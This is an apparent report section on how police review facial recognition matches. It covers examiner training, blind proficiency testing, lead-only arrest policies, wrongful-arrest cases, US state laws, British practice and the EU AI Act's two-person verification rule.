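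Training may not explain all of the examiners' advantage, because they had three months to work on the 20 pairs with their usual tools, while students finished in one sitting. Professional habits may also have helped, since people with any kind of forensic training gave fewer highly confident answers. When a pair showed two different people, examiners were highly confident that they were the same person in only 0.9 percent of judgements.

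Super-recognisers had no formal training, so an agency could look for people like them among its existing staff. But one good test score can be partly luck. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites research by Bate and colleagues on 30 police officers whom earlier screening had identified as super-recognisers. Only three of them did consistently well on three difficult face-matching tests. An agency should test candidates more than once. The tests should use images like those in its own cases and include pairs of different people whose faces its software scores as very similar.

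White, Towler and colleagues advised the UK Parliament in 2021 (*Human oversight of Facial Recognition Technology in forensic applications*) that selecting people who are good at recognising faces improves accuracy much more than training does. They described this ability as a stable trait, largely genetic and separate from general intelligence. They warned that commercial training courses are often ineffective, even when trainees rate them highly.

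### What training can and cannot do

A review of 12 published studies, also cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, found that the training face reviewers typically receive did not improve accuracy overall compared with control groups. In half the studies, accuracy was lower after training. Long professional training may work better, but its effects are hard to separate from the ability of the people who choose that career.

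Short courses could still improve reliance without making anyone better at comparing faces. They can teach reviewers that a score of 93 is not a 93 percent chance of a match, and that everyone on a candidate list may be innocent. In Skitka's flight simulator study, people followed fewer wrong instructions when the two kinds of automation error had been explained to them in advance. An agency should therefore measure how a course changes response bias (c) as well as sensitivity (d′), and check that trainees have not simply become more reluctant to accept any match.

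Many users have had no training of either kind. In a 2023 audit cited by Stewart and Kukucka, the US Government Accountability Office found that only 5 percent of the FBI's users had completed formal training. The audit did not cover the local police departments responsible for most of the known wrongful arrests. It also counted who had completed training but did not measure how accurately trained or untrained users compared faces. If an agency sent everyone on a course, its completion rate would rise, but its identifications might not become more accurate.

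Reviewers gain little from experience without feedback, which ordinary casework rarely provides. A reviewer who rejects the culprit may never hear of that person again, and a guilty plea does not prove that a match was correct. Reviewers need feedback from cases where the correct answer is known.

### Test cases hidden in the workload

Many forensic laboratories already use proficiency tests, but examiners usually know when they are taking one. Scurich and Albright argue that such tests are a poor guide to accuracy in casework. They report that firearms examiners typically get 1 percent or less of the questions wrong on tests from one major provider, whose president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier.

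A declared test can also cause mistakes. In 2023 the same provider sent examiners four bullets to compare with one from a known gun. None of the four came from that gun, and one was easy to rule out. For the other three, 19 percent of the examiners' answers were false matches. Some examiners later said they had assumed at least one bullet had to match. A colleague who knew the first examiner's conclusion had verified one of the wrong answers.

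Examiners behave differently when they know they are being tested, and hidden tests avoid this problem. Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues, in *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination*, describe how Dutch police submitted 21 tests to the national forensic institute as real cases in 2015 and 2016. These produced 53 conclusions, but 31 concerned cartridge cases that came from the same gun, so at most 22 could reveal a false match. Even if examiners got all 22 right, the true rate of false matches could plausibly be as high as 13 percent. A hidden testing programme has to run for years, or across several laboratories, before it can measure rare errors.

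Such a programme can also expose failures that the examiner did not cause. In the blind fingerprint tests described by CSAFE (2025), the correct source appeared in the top ten AFIS results only 41.7 percent of the time, although the quality of the prints predicted 53.4 percent. An examiner who looked only at the top ten and never made a mistake would still have missed more than half the sources. Tests that give examiners one pair of prints at a time cannot detect such misses.

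A police force could run similar tests of face searches. A supervisor would take a surveillance-style image of a volunteer and submit it as an ordinary request, with an older photograph of the same person in the gallery for some tests but not others. The tests without the photograph show how often analysts pick an innocent person. The tests with it show how often the software leaves the right person off the list, and how often analysts overlook that person when the software does list them. The supervisor must intercept each result before it reaches a detective, because a wrong pick would otherwise put a real person under suspicion.

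One hidden test a week for a year would give about 50 results. If analysts picked an innocent person in 20 percent of 50 searches where the right photograph was missing, the true rate would probably lie between about 10 and 33 percent. That is precise enough to reveal a serious problem in a team but not to rank individual analysts. Each analyst can still learn from the results if the supervisor explains the answer soon after the decision. The tests need to include convincing wrong candidates, because if the software's top choice were always right, the feedback would teach analysts to trust it too much.

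## What the law lets a match justify

Hidden tests can show how often a team picks the wrong person, but no team will be right every time, so the law also has to settle what police may do with a match that could be wrong. In the United States, police need *probable cause* to arrest someone, which means enough evidence for a reasonable person to believe the suspect committed the crime. Departments that use face recognition commonly tell officers that a match is only an investigative lead. Officers may use it to decide whom to investigate, but they need other evidence before making an arrest.

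### Whether the lead-only rule changes behaviour

The International Association of Chiefs of Police describes a face recognition search result as "a strong clue, and nothing more". Detroit's police adopted a similar policy in September 2019, with a warning in capital letters that a result is not a positive identification. Wessler (2024), writing for the ACLU in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, quotes both and argues that such warnings do not work.

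The rule itself is sensible. In the earlier search of one million photographs, a candidate had a 31 percent chance of being the culprit. That is enough to justify finding out where someone was on the day of a theft, but not enough to justify jailing them.

Officers do not always follow rules that require evidence beyond a match. The Washington Post found 15 departments that had arrested people without independent evidence, in most cases against their own rules. Wessler describes a Louisiana agency whose contract with Clearview AI required officers to do more research before relying on a result. Officers there obtained a warrant based on a search alone, and Randal Quran Reid, who had never been to Louisiana, spent nearly a week in jail. In an Indiana case, a detective got a warrant by stating only that he had watched the footage and used Clearview's software to "positively identify" the suspect.

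The Markup's *These Wrongly Arrested Black Men Say a California Bill Would Let Police* (2024) reports that an instruction not to arrest on a match alone also failed to protect Alonzo Sawyer, who spent nine days in jail in Maryland. Nijeer Parks, whom New Jersey police wrongly arrested in 2019, opposed the California bill, arguing that police "are not going to do their job" once the software has produced a match.

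These cases show that the rule can fail but not how often, because they leave out the times when officers followed it, as West Fargo police did with the match to Angela Lipps. A fairer test would be to count how many arrest files contained independent evidence before and after a department adopted the rule.

### Following the rule and still arresting the wrong person

Officers can also make the same mistake while obeying the rule. Wessler points out that a line-up counts as further investigation, even if police build it around a look-alike that the software found. In February 2023, more than three years after the city adopted its policy, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. Their warrant relied on a false match and a witness who had picked her photograph. Detroit's police chief later acknowledged that going straight from a match to a line-up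 can "taint" the line-up.

Wessler concludes that bans are the best solution, and reports that more than 20 US jurisdictions, including Boston and San Francisco, had barred police from using face recognition by 2024. In September 2026, members of Congress revived a bill for a federal moratorium that would require federal biometric systems to have explicit authorisation from Congress (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*).

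A ban would prevent arrests that start with a wrong match, but police would also lose leads from correct matches. They would probably rely more on witnesses and tips, which also cause wrongful arrests. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Wessler also concedes that nobody knows why the warnings fail. Possible reasons include trust in computers, poor training, racism, pressure to close cases and a lack of consequences. The right remedy depends on the reason. Training could help an officer who misunderstands what the software does, but it would do little if the officer understands the software and wants to close the case.

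### Evidence that does not depend on the face

Supporters of stricter rules can reply that Wessler's cases count only against vague instructions such as "further investigation", which can mean almost anything. A better rule would require evidence that does not depend on what the suspect looks like.

Suppose police check the phone records of the candidate who has a 31 percent chance of being the culprit, and that 90 percent of culprits' phones, but only 5 percent of innocent candidates' phones, were near the crime at the time. If the candidate's phone was there, the chance of guilt rises to about 89 percent, and if it was not, the chance falls to about 5 percent. A witness who picks a very close look-alike from a line-up raises the chance only to about 55 percent. The phone records would be weaker evidence against someone who lives next door to the crime scene, so police still have to consider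 possible innocent explanations.

Detroit accepted a rule of this kind in June 2024, when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit. Its police may no longer arrest someone on a match alone, or on a match and a line-up that follows directly from it. Before holding a line-up, they need independent, reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. The settlement also requires training on the technology's risks and an audit of every case since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A court can enforce these terms for four years.

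The settlement directly addresses the mistake in Woodruff's case, and the threat of court action gives the department a reason to comply. But no one has published a measurement of its effect. Wrongful arrests can take years to become public, so a few years without a reported case in one city would prove little. Tracking the share of warrant applications that include independent evidence would show the effect sooner.

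### Osorio v. Kilmer

Department policies and settlements bind only the police forces that adopt them. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky considered whether the US Constitution forbids an arrest based on a match alone.

Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. According to ID Tech, the complaint alleges that Kilmer relied solely on face recognition, although under department policy a match was only a lead and could not establish a suspect's identity.

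Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. He also found "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained the warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

That finding weakens the defence that a judge approved the warrant, which Fargo's police chief used in the Lipps case.

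Kilmer denied wrongdoing and claimed *qualified immunity*, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. Meredith rejected this defence for now. At this stage of a lawsuit, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so Osorio still has to prove them. Kilmer can raise immunity again once both sides have gathered evidence, and could also appeal. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling.

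The decision also leaves open how much corroboration is enough. A detective could argue that he corroborated the match by comparing the two photographs himself. If courts accepted that, the rule would prevent very few arrests, because someone nearly always looks at the faces.

A line-up raises the same problem. In August 2025 another federal judge dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit, as White (2025) reported in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*. Detroit police had a witness as well as a match, unlike the detective in Osorio's complaint. If courts treat a witness's pick from such a line-up as corroboration, the principle in *Osorio* will protect only people whom no witness picked from a line-up.

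Someone in Osorio's position may get little help from the department's policy. Under a model policy that the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) wrote for local police, a proven violation can result only in internal discipline or criminal charges. An earlier version, the League's *Facial Recognition* (2023), stated that it did not increase employees' civil liability. A lead-only policy on these terms restrains officers only if their own managers or a prosecutor enforce it.

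### State laws and the right to know about a search

Some states have turned the lead-only rule into law. Under Maine's 2021 law, a match alone is not probable cause for an arrest or a search, as the ACLU of Maine explained when the bill was before the legislature. The state's motor vehicle bureau must also collect data on the facial recognition searches police request. Washington State similarly limits using a match as the only basis for probable cause.

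Maryland's law, in force since October 2024, is stricter. A match can support probable cause only alongside independently obtained evidence, and police may use face recognition only to investigate certain crimes. The word "independently" could exclude a line-up built around the match, depending on how judges interpret it. Agencies must also audit their own compliance every year.

Limiting searches to serious crimes reduces how many innocent people end up on candidate lists, but does not make any particular match more reliable. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) proposes requiring warrants for face recognition searches. A judge could then reject a search that used a poor probe image or involved a trivial case. But a judge who approved the search before police ran it would not yet know who the candidates were, so a second judge would still need to examine the evidence before an arrest.

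Kentucky's rules focus more on the software. The Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet's model policy allows only algorithms that NIST has evaluated and requires a minimum accuracy for every demographic group, though it leaves the percentage blank. Such a requirement could reduce false matches, but it does not stop officers from relying too heavily on those that remain. The policy also requires agencies to keep records of every search, which could help show how officers use the results.

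ID Tech reports that a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. Two other bills would order the attorney general to study how police use face recognition and AI, and to recommend statewide policies. Their sponsors want to understand current practice before deciding on restrictions (Janoski, 2026, *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software*).

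New Jersey defendants already have a stronger right to learn about a face recognition search. In June 2026, the state's Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *State v. Miles* that prosecutors must disclose any use of face recognition and how it contributed to the case, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026). The Jersey Vindicator reports that the court rejected automatically applying a 13-item disclosure list from a 2023 ruling. Judges will decide case by case what must be disclosed, but defendants should generally receive basic information about the system.

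Disclosure to the defence comes too late to prevent a wrongful arrest, though a detective who expects this scrutiny may investigate more carefully. It can also help a defence lawyer discover that the probe was blurred or that another candidate ranked higher. In a Cleveland homicide case, *State v. Tolbert*, the ACLU of Ohio has argued that police improperly hid their reliance on a Clearview search when they applied for a search warrant. If police had a duty to tell the judge about the search when applying for a warrant, the disclosure would come early enough to stop a mistake.

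States that now restrict face recognition could lose those restrictions. The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (2026) warns that a proposed federal framework would override state AI laws without setting any minimum standard for police.

### The British position

Police in England and Wales make most arrests without a warrant. To do so, an officer needs reasonable grounds to suspect someone of an offence and to believe that the arrest is necessary. No specific law sets out how far a face match can supply those grounds. Liberty Investigates reported in April 2026 that police use of facial recognition still depended on a patchwork of data protection and human rights law.

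The government opened a consultation on new legislation in December 2025. The Home Office said the new laws would let police use face recognition "with greater confidence and more often". All five people who have served as the permanent biometrics commissioner, an independent watchdog, have called for stronger regulation. After Alvi Choudhury's arrest became public, the campaign group Liberty (2026) called for an immediate halt to the rollout until there is independent oversight.

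For now, people who are wrongly arrested mostly have to rely on complaints and lawsuits. In November 2025, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom officers had wrongly arrested over stalking offences. He had been 32nd on the software's candidate list, too low for blind faith in its ranking to explain the arrest. Someone probably looked through the list and thought his face was the best likeness. A warning about trusting the computer might not have prevented that mistake.

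### Two people and a warning about automation bias

The European Union's AI Act addresses over-reliance more directly. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (a term the article uses), and disregard or reverse the system's output.

The article adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule can cover a police face search, but not a passport gate that only checks whether travellers are who they claim to be.

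The two-person rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A country could therefore exempt officials whose mistakes can put someone in jail. For searches after a crime, Article 26 separately bars police from making a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the system's output. Like the American lead-only rule, this safeguard depends heavily on what "solely" means.

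The experiments described earlier suggest that explaining automation bias helps a little, and that a second reviewer is most useful when the two reviewers judge independently. The Act requires separate verification, but does not explicitly require that the second person not know the first person's answer.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027. On that timetable, nobody will be able to measure their effect before 2028. A separate ban has applied since February 2025. It covers most live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for certain serious threats and crimes.

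### Who checks whether police comply

The rules differ in which mistakes they target and who would notice a breach.

| Rule | Mistake it targets | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Lead-only department policy | Arrest on a match alone | Usually the department itself |
| Detroit settlement | Arrest on a match and a line-up built around it | A court, for four years, with an audit of past cases |
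| Maine's law | Arrest or search on a match alone | Courts, helped by state data on search requests |
| Maryland's law | Arrest without independently obtained evidence | Courts and yearly audits by the agencies themselves |
| New Jersey disclosure ruling | Searches that defendants never learn about | Defence lawyers and trial judges |
| New Jersey warrant bill | Too much weight on a match in a warrant application | Nobody yet, because it is not law |
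| Current British law | Arrest without reasonable grounds | Courts, if the person sues |
| EU AI Act | Over-reliance by a single reviewer, and decisions based solely on a match | National authorities, which will receive annual reports on use |

No published study appears to have tested whether any of these rules reduces wrongful arrests. Maryland is one of the better places to do so. Researchers could compare Maryland arrest files from before and after October 2024 with files from a state that did not change its law, and count how often police had evidence unrelated to the suspect's face.

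All these rules target over-reliance or secrecy, and none requires police to check whether they dismissed a correct match. Some, such as a requirement that two reviewers agree, may cause police to miss more culprits. A legislature may reasonably prefer that to more false accusations, but an audit of arrests alone would not show how many culprits were missed.

### Whether a required human check makes the software safer

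In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that, like many of these rules, require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them. As a result, a required human check can make a faulty tool seem acceptable without making it safe. It can also shift the blame for mistakes from the agency that bought the tool to its operator. The ACLU of New Jersey (2022) similarly warned that wrong face recognition matches can mislead the analysts who are supposed to catch them.

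British police have used the human check much as Green describes. According to Liberty Investigates, forces knew that a lower threshold made the results of their national face search more biased, but lobbied to keep that threshold because it produced more possible matches. They argued that the bias posed little risk because people would make the final decision on any arrest, but that check did not protect Choudhury.

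Defenders of human oversight can answer that an imperfect check is better than none. Even the untrained volunteers in the study by Edakoth and colleagues rejected most of the hardest false matches. Because no one can cross-examine an algorithm, requiring a person to decide also gives a wrongly arrested suspect someone to question in court. Osorio, for example, could sue a detective.

Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its planned human oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the tool. This puts the burden of proof on the agency rather than on the people it might wrongly arrest. Green does not propose removing people from these decisions.

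For a face search, the agency could start by measuring what happens when it lowers the threshold. Suppose the change raises the number of innocent candidates per search from one to three. If reviewers accept the closest look-alike 21 percent of the time and each of the two who are easier to rule out 8.5 percent of the time, they accept an average of 0.38 innocent people per search, up from 0.21. Reviewers still reject most of the extra false matches, but nearly twice as many innocent people become suspects. A force that wants the lower threshold should have to show that the additional culprits it finds justify the additional innocent suspects.
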